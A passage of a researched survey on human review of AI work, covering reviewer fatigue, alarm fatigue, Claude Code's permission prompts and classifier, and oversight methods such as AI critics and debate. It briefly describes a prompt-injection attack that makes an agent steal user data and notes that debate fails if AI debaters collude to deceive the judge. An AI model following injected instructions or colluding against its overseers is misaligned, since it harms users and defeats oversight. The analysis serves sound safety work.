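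Lykouris and Weng compare their rule with an ideal plan that has the same review capacity but no waiting. Without human review, the shortfall from that ideal can grow in proportion to the longest time that posts circulate. With their rule it grows only with the square root of that time, and they prove that no deterministic rule can improve on that rate. If posts circulate 100 times as long, the shortfall can rise 100-fold without human review but only tenfold under their rule. A version of the rule that has to learn how harmful each type of post is keeps one place at the front of the queue for a post whose label would improve later automated decisions.

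Both papers assume that a reviewer always finds the right answer, so in the earlier notation *h* is 1 and *g* is 0. Neither accounts for reviewers hurrying when the queue is long or becoming less accurate late in a shift.

### Reviewers who tire

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let accuracy change with the number of items a person has reviewed. It rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. With the middle values of the ranges they used for one set of photographs, and sessions of 200 photographs, accuracy peaks at 90% after about a dozen reviews. After *n* reviews it is then

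$$w(n) = 0.45+\frac{0.45}{1+e^{\,0.075\,(n-75)}}$$

This gives the reviewer an accuracy of 84% after 50 reviews, 68% after 75 and 51% after 100. The AI averaged 65% on these photographs, so after about 78 reviews she is less accurate than the AI on a typical photograph. Until about her 103rd review, she can still help with photographs where the AI has only an even chance of being right. The routing threshold should therefore change during the shift even if the queue is empty.

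Zhang and colleagues trained a system called FALCON to choose between the AI and the reviewer based on the photograph and the reviewer's workload so far. They compared it with four earlier methods. The figures below average FALCON's accuracy over every division of the work, from all human to all AI.

| Simulated fatigue | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Normal | 73.1% | 76.9% |
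| Rapid | 67.4% | 72.4% |

Those systems had trained on the specific fatigue pattern. Without such tuning, FALCON led by 2.5 to 4.6 points. Dividing the work also beat leaving all of it to either party under normal and rapid fatigue, but not under slight fatigue.

It is unclear whether tracking fatigue produced FALCON's lead. In the simulation, a tired reviewer is equally likely to err on any photograph, and every review tires her equally, so her expected number of right answers depends only on how many photographs she gets. For a fixed number of reviews, the best policy is to send her the photographs on which the AI is weakest, however tired she is. FALCON's lead at equal workloads must therefore come mostly from identifying those photographs better. The earlier methods may have treated the effects of a simulated reviewer's fatigue as a sign that the photograph was difficult.

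The experiments involved no people, and the fatigue curve was an assumption whose general shape Zhang and colleagues took from psychological research. As a check, they also simulated a decline that Cowley and Gale had reported for mammogram readers in 1997, from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again came first. The reported decline supports the idea that reviewers can tire by about as much as the simulation assumed, but a manager could not use the curve to decide when a particular reviewer should stop. The model also allows no recovery within a session, so it cannot be used to estimate the benefit of a break.

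### Responses to overload

Suppose 13 items an hour reach a reviewer who can clear 12. The quickest remedy is to raise the threshold for human review. If the three least valuable items an hour keep their automated verdicts, arrivals fall to 10 and the average time returns to half an hour. If the evaluator is right on 95% of those three, about one more wrong verdict gets through every seven hours. This is worthwhile when the extra items are ordinary. But if the surge consists of something new that the evaluator handles badly, a higher threshold would remove human review when it is most useful.

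An organisation can delay action until a person has reviewed the item. This makes more sense for a payment that nobody can recover than for a forum post that a moderator can remove later. Delay prevents harm while the item waits, but it doesn't shorten the queue. If reviewers clear 12 items an hour and 13 arrive, about 40 are waiting after 40 hours, and a new one takes more than three hours to reach the front. If arrivals then drop to 10 an hour, the backlog takes about 20 hours to clear. Delay can therefore help a team through a busy week, but not through a permanent rise in arrivals above its capacity.

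Adding a second reviewer has a much larger effect than the doubling of capacity suggests. If two people shared one queue with 13 arrivals an hour, the average item would take about seven minutes, including five for the review itself. Each person would review 52 items in an eight-hour day instead of 96. If their accuracy declined according to the formula above, it would be 83% on the day's last item instead of 53%. However, each reviewer would be idle almost half the time, and qualified reviewers may be hard to find.

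The remaining option is to limit intake. arXiv, the largest repository for research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, did this on 1 October 2026. Its volunteer moderators check every submission before it appears. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restrained the few people who went far above it. AI has raised that limit without giving moderators more hours. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

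arXiv now lets each person submit two papers a month, in any field. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time, 闻乐 (2026) reports for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay good papers by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). This is the delay to others in the queue formula, and most of it falls on authors who did not cause it.

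arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October despite its cap on papers per submitter, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.9% a month over the previous two years. One month of data cannot show how many papers would have arrived without the cap. But the cap doesn't limit the number of submitters, and about 21,100 people sending two papers each could produce October's total. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit.

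The cap could still help if moderators now spend less time on the heaviest submitters and other authors wait less. Waiting times would be better evidence of this than the number of submissions.

Avasthi (2026) objects that "human bandwidth" now determines how much science enters the record, although some researchers can produce sound results much faster with AI. Because arXiv's cap does not depend on content, it treats a careful third paper worse than a careless first one. A routing rule could in principle tell them apart, but only with an automated evaluator good enough to judge the papers. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap, meant partly to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools.

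## Alarm fatigue and the loss of attention to rare dangers

A team can have enough hours to clear its queue and still let a dangerous item through, because a reviewer who has just dismissed fifty warnings may barely look at the next one. Alarm fatigue is people's tendency to respond less to warnings when most of them prove false or trivial. People often use the term for two other effects. Reviewers tend to miss rare things even if no alarm has misled them, and they may become less accurate the longer they work without a break. The distinction matters because removing false alarms would do little for a tired reviewer.

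### The share of alarms that are true

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the catch rate (the share of bad items that an evaluator flags) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of good items that it flags). Out of *N* items, the evaluator flags *Nbs* bad ones and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* good ones. The *N* cancels, so the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s+(1-b)\,f}$$

On real actions, Anthropic measured *s* = 0.934 and *f* = 0.085 for Claude Code's fast filter. Adding the slower reasoning step lowers *s* to 0.83 and *f* to 0.004. The base rate is unknown, so the table uses three assumed values.

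| Dangerous actions | True alarms, fast filter alone | True alarms, filter then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the fast filter's alarms would work for nearly eight hours to find one real danger. With the reasoning step, she would need about half an hour.

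Dividing the true alarms by the false ones shows which number matters most:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{s}{f}$$

Catching every danger would raise the fast filter's share of true alarms only from 1.1% to 1.2%, because its catch rate, *s*, was already close to 1. Halving its false-alarm rate, *f*, would nearly double the share. At this base rate, an evaluator that catches 83% of dangers could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 1,200 if half of its alarms are to be true.

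Computer security teams have known about this problem for more than two decades. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Axelsson showed that even a very accurate intrusion detector produces too many false alarms when attacks are rare. The survey also cites measurements from one large security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

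A reviewer who dismissed every alarm from the fast filter without reading it would be right 99% of the time. By Chow's rule, she should still investigate every alarm if missing a danger is more than about 92 times as bad as doing an investigation, and losing a production database surely is. But she feels the effort of every investigation, while she may never see a real danger during her shift.

### Slower responses to mostly false alarms

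Hospitals have the longest experience with alarm fatigue. In adult intensive care, devices sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 1.8 minutes, and more than 80% require no action, according to figures cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared these times with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

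| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the slowdown was very uneven. In the group with the most alarms, nurses answered half within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest. But they took 57.6 minutes to answer three quarters, compared with 17.8 minutes in the group with the fewest. Nurses seem to have answered some alarms promptly and left others for a very long time.

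The delays could reflect good judgement as well as fatigue. Only 1% of the ward's alarms for clinical conditions needed any action, so most of the delays would have harmed nobody. Bonafide and colleagues also had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A patient whose monitor sounds constantly may have a nurse who is busier in other ways.

A larger study at the same hospital supports the more favourable reading. The team filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses reached those patients in under a minute on average. Bonafide, who also led this study, suggests that the nurses were highly skilled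 at predicting which alarms would matter. An average over only 50 alarms, though, could easily hide a rare and serious delay.

The evidence that alarm fatigue kills patients is indirect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that the FDA and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed some fatal incidents to fatigue. But a broken device or a badly chosen setting can also cause an alarm-related death. Investigators also review a death already knowing which alarm mattered, which the nurse did not know at the time. Fatigue has probably contributed to deaths, but these reports cannot show how many patients would have lived with fewer alarms.

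There is more data on drug-interaction warnings, which appear when a doctor orders a medicine that may react badly with another. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of these warnings. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%, so a high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are careless. Only five of the studies measured what happened to patients.

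A second review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025), found eight studies with 43,413 patients that compared care with and without the warnings. The warnings changed what doctors prescribed, roughly doubling the odds of the intended response. Harmful interactions were somewhat less common with warnings, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the warnings help patients so little even when doctors act on them, doctors may be able to ignore many of them without much harm.

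Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders, such as notices that a patient was due a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug warnings sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

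If the 30% figure reflects cause and effect, adding reminders soon reduces the total number that clinicians accept. Going from three reminders per visit to four multiplies the number shown by 4/3 and the chance of accepting each by 0.7, so the number accepted falls by about 7%. The median clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit. However, the figure comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may differ in ways that the adjustments for patients' illnesses did not capture.

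Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months and found no sign that clinicians simply got used to them, since acceptance did not decline after an initial peak. An earlier study they cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for messages asking doctors to recruit patients into a clinical trial. The number of reminders and their repetition therefore seem to explain alarm fatigue better than familiarity alone, at least for reminders about ordinary care.

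Security teams have the worst ratio of false alarms to true ones and the least evidence about its effects. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines what analysts think about their alarms but does not measure how many attacks they miss. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), researchers showed real alarms to 12 employees of a working security centre, who judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could seldom give a correct justification.

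Judging 83% of alerts correctly is a good score on a small set, but it would be inadequate in a stream where one alert in 10,000 is real. An analyst with that accuracy on both real and false alerts would escalate about 2,000 false alerts for every real attack they escalated.

The usual example of harm is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. According to a column in SC Media, Target's tools detected the malware and sent alerts, but staff overlooked them after dealing with many false ones. *CORTEX* (2025) also cites the case as a warning about too many alerts. The theft shows that a team can receive a true warning and fail to act, but one case cannot establish that false alarms were the reason. In a 2019 study, Kokulu and colleagues argued that false positives did not significantly affect how the centres they studied operated. *Can SOC Operators Explain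 their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* cites that study as a dissenting view.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss rare things when they have had no false warnings. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

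People may miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from its background, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change.

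Becoming less willing to report a target when targets are rare can be sensible. Assume that people searching for frequent targets wrongly report a target in 5% of the images without one. In the standard statistical model, a drop in willingness large enough to raise misses from 7% to 30% would cut these false reports to about 0.5%. In 10,000 images with 100 targets, people would miss 23 more targets but make about 450 fewer false reports. They would make fewer mistakes in total, so the shift does harm only if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false report, as it certainly is for a weapon or a tumour.

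People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking studies in which searchers then looked at fewer objects in each image and were quicker to answer that nothing was there. A reviewer of a long code change could make the same mistake by reading only the first few files.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to it, and that drivers overlook road hazards more often when hazards are rare. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease, so radiologists work at a prevalence far below the range where laboratory volunteers do well.

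The size of the effect in real workplaces is less certain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. That feedback makes it obvious that most images contain nothing to find. Few reviewers get feedback so quickly, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect in their jobs. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

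Without feedback, people can shift the other way. In experiments where they classify items that vary along a continuous scale, they often widen a category as its clear examples become rare. That could happen to reviewers who rate how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour looks, since suspicion comes in degrees. After weeks without a serious case, they might start to flag behaviour they would once have ignored. An organisation that tracked only the number of flags would then see no sign that serious cases had disappeared.

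Routing partly protects reviewers from the low-prevalence effect because it concentrates the bad items among those sent to them. But it also makes the items that pass harder to check. In the opening example, only about one in 940 of those items was bad, and few experiments have tested people on targets that rare.

### Decline over time

Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They detected fewer of these jumps after half an hour, and he recommended limiting shifts to that length. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. The fatigue curve assumed for FALCON's simulated reviewers is a steep version of it.

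Real radiologists do not seem to behave like that. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed readings by 360 experts of mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. They measured how accuracy changed as experts read mammograms from up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Cancer detection did not decline significantly. The share of women called back for more tests fell from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% at the 200th woman, mostly because experts raised fewer false alarms. Reading time also fell, from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

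Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could test whether callbacks fell because easier cases came later in a session, since the two experts read each batch in opposite orders in half of the underlying trial. Callbacks fell during the session for both experts.

The result leaves room for a modest decline. The estimated odds of detecting cancer fell by 0.2% for every five extra women, which compounds to an 8% fall over 200 women, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. That range rules out a decline like FALCON's, but a loss of several per cent would still matter in a national programme. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a small decline, with 5% fewer cancers detected after 100 cases, alongside a 19% fall in false alarms. It could not rule out that harder cases came earlier.

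Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies on vigilance in a medical database but only four earlier ones from real workplaces. Two were the Norwegian study and the original wartime report, and the other two found no decline. In one of these, airport screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes, with breaks when they chose, detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes.

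The task probably explains much of the difference. A radar signal disappears if nobody notices it in time, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has finished. The experts in England also set their own pace and chose their own breaks. Reviewing a proposed code change resembles reading mammograms in both respects, while watching an agent act in real time is closer to watching radar. Nurses answering bedside alarms also can't choose when they have to react, and in the larger hospital study their response times rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, HealthExec reports. If that rate held for six hours, response times would more than double.

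### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Coding agents that ask permission before each action combine frequent prompts, rare dangers and long sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who used Claude Code for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the experiment measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. An outside research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

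Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
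|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. People caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If people's errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so asking a person to approve everything the classifier allows would add many prompts but very little safety.

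Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The drop fits alarm fatigue, since nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless, but it fits the low-prevalence effect and tiredness equally well. Testers who clicked quickly may also have got through more prompts and so been overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late, which could explain some of the drop. Randomly assigning each tester to see the command after a fixed number of prompts would remove this bias.

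Anthropic also reports that, outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex. It may be right, but the rate alone is weak evidence. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only dangerous actions would approve 99.9% of prompts.

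More tellingly, many users switched off some or all of the warning prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of single prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more carefully. However, a plan covers many actions, and one objectionable step is enough for a user to reject it. If users objected to each step independently at the same 3% rate, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans without paying any more attention to each step. They may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

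### How far the result carries

The 13.6% figure probably understates how well developers protect their own work. The testers were working on unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own at stake. A command that would wipe a company's database may look harmless to someone who knows she is in a test environment. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Regular users have also clicked through far more prompts than anyone could in one session.

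Comparing the testers with the classifier also requires their false-alarm rates, but Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in this experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic measured a low false-alarm rate earlier in the year, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result here, although that measurement used a different set of actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

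Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to justify a new default setting, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also reported data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged a larger share of auto mode sessions, including many harmless ones, auto mode would look safer than it was.

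An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it does not check edits to files within a project. Those tasks were harder than the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that the classifier's advantage over people is smaller when the user's permission is unclear.

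Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe. He writes that "Confirmation fatigue is real". But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a software package's documentation could tell the agent to run a second package, which then steals the user's data. He doubts that any classifier could reliably recognise such an attack.

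Anthropic answers that worry with an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models without such protection. The 720 attempts were ten repeats each of 72 scenarios, so they cover less variety than 720 different attempts would. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would prefer to keep agents away from any data or tools that an attacker could use to do harm.

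His proposal would help however people behave, because an agent cannot delete a database it has no access to. The experiment tested people who had to approve a long series of routine actions, so it provides little evidence about a person who reviews one high-stakes change with time to think. It therefore does not contradict Anthropic's advice to keep careful human review for high-stakes actions.

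### Remedies that researchers have measured

The most direct remedy is to show fewer alarms. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a medical centre that stopped showing drug-interaction warnings of intermediate severity. The share of medication orders that triggered a warning of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

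The totals suggest that the acceptance rate rose because the system dropped warnings that doctors almost always rejected, not because doctors were paying more attention. Out of every 10,000 orders, the number with warnings fell from 2,560 to 1,600, and the number of accepted warnings fell from about 136 to 118. So the 960 orders that no longer triggered a warning had previously led to only about 17 acceptances, a rate below 2%. Dropping those warnings would raise the average acceptance rate even if doctors read the remaining ones exactly as before. The change was still worthwhile if those 17 acceptances mattered less than 960 interruptions. An organisation can judge that only by looking at what the 17 were.

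Removing repeated alerts may be safer than removing a whole class of warning, because it loses less information. In Ancker and colleagues' study, more than a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug warnings repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Delaying alarms briefly can also help where problems often resolve themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them, but someone would first have to check that no baby needed help within that time.

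Changing the settings is not always enough. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that one intensive care unit adjusted its alarm limits, disabled several kinds of alarm and gave staff a short training session, but did not adequately reduce alarm fatigue. Training with a written manual did somewhat better elsewhere. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the training and 46.9% afterwards, though they still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half.

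Suppressing false alarms also carries a risk that can grow unnoticed. Security teams often add exceptions to a detection rule so that it ignores a harmless pattern, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each one lowers *f*, but may also lower *s* if an attacker's behaviour fits the pattern. Claude Code users' standing permissions create the same problem, and auto mode sets aside the broadest ones, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. An organisation could do something similar by giving every exception an expiry date.

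Another approach is to sort warnings into tiers, so that only the most serious interrupt the user. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* compares hospitals with and without tiers. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most serious warnings with tiers and 34% without, but the tiered systems used a hard stop that blocked the order, so clinicians had no choice. At the next level down, which is a fairer comparison, they accepted 29% with tiers and 11% without. Tiers may well have helped there, although the hospitals could have differed in other ways. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* concludes that the evidence for tiers comes from single-site studies, as does the evidence for making clinicians justify overrides and for using machine learning to suppress warnings.

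Rare targets need a different remedy, because people miss them even without false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including making people slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether each answer was right. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images, but also raised more false alarms. Planting errors in a reviewer's queue works on a similar principle.

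For coding agents, the main alternative to constant prompts is to bundle many small decisions into one larger one. A user can approve a plan before the work starts and inspect the finished change, while a classifier checks the steps between. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. A user who previously saw 90 prompts in a day's work would now see about ten, and could spend nine times as long on each. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show whether she would then notice a dangerous step. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with the dangerous command hidden in a plan.

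## Methods that make each minute of human review go further

A developer who reviews ten plans instead of ninety prompts has more time for each one, but she still has to find any problems. Most proposals for scalable oversight have AI systems do part of that search. The aim is to lower *t*, the minutes a review takes, or raise *h*, the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, in the earlier formula for gain per minute. Researchers have usually measured accuracy but seldom timed the reviewer. A method that improves accuracy but doubles review time may leave a team with a fixed number of hours no better off.

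### Critique

In the simplest method, an AI critic lists possible faults and the reviewer decides which are real. This saves time if she can check an alleged fault faster than she could have found it, and if the critic doesn't list too many false ones.

OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes over each critique. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist and made more trivial complaints.

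Critiques that caught more real bugs also tended to contain more invented ones. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

Here *r* is a second model's score for the quality of the critique, *n* is the number of passages the critique criticises, and *λ* is a setting the researchers chose. A higher *λ* favours longer critiques, which find more real problems but also make more false claims. The researchers did not know which setting would help reviewers most. That depends partly on how long a reviewer needs to dismiss a false claim.

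Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer invented bugs but were no more complete. Because contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, they would probably not catch a bug it missed. The main results compare the quality of the critiques and don't show whether starting from CriticGPT's critique shortened those 50 minutes.

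Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much reviewer time critiques could save. CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor re-examined the answer using the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors did so in only 6% of cases. If both kinds of review took equally long, a reviewer would find a bad answer in about one of every four reviews instead of one in seventeen. Part of that gain comes from CriticGPT choosing which answers to re-examine, and some contractors may have believed a critique that was wrong.

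By late 2025, OpenAI was running an AI reviewer on every pull request in its own repositories and on more than 100,000 outside ones a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they chose to miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They want the reviewer to make the comments that maximise

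$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose catching a real bug now saves two hours later, and a false alarm does five minutes' worth of harm beyond the time spent checking it. A comment that takes ten minutes to check is then worth making if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. If it takes an hour to check, the chance must exceed 52%. An hour is realistic for a difficult comment. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled dismissing comments on her own code more than once, then finding after an hour's investigation that they were right.

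When the comments are used only to train a coding model, the team prefers a reviewer that catches as many faults as possible, since no developer has to read the false alarms. Raising precision doesn't always mean missing more faults. Giving the AI reviewer access to the whole repository and letting it run code made it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 53% on those written by people. An author may agree with a comment but postpone the fix, or make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer, so these rates only roughly indicate how many comments are right. The rates also don't measure correlated errors. Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, and a fault it overlooks in both roles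 produces no comment. In a test on known bugs, cutting the reviewer's computing budget reduced its catch rate faster on Codex's code than on human-written code.

None of these figures is in minutes. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) comes closer, reporting that the average time to merge a pull request has fallen 58% since the company introduced its own review bot. But time to merge includes time spent waiting. If a change waits two days for a half-hour review, faster feedback could halve the delay without saving the reviewer any work.

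### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides which has won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Their central hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

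*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request. One AI system defends the code it has written, and another attacks it. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the defender responds by tracing the function step by step. The attacker disputes a single step, a call to a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The attacker replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up which version is running, which might take a minute, and never reads the rest of the pull request.

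If the attacker is wrong about the version, the reviewer can approve the whole change, because a capable attacker would have used a better objection if it had one. This reasoning requires an attacker that can find the worst fault and will expose it. It fails if the two systems cooperate to deceive the reviewer.

In theory, debate can save the judge a great deal of work. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. One states the result at the halfway point, the other picks the half that contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

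Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a more general result for calculations made of *s* simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that location, the gate's stated output and its two inputs, so the number of bits she needs is at most

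$$\log_2 s + 3$$

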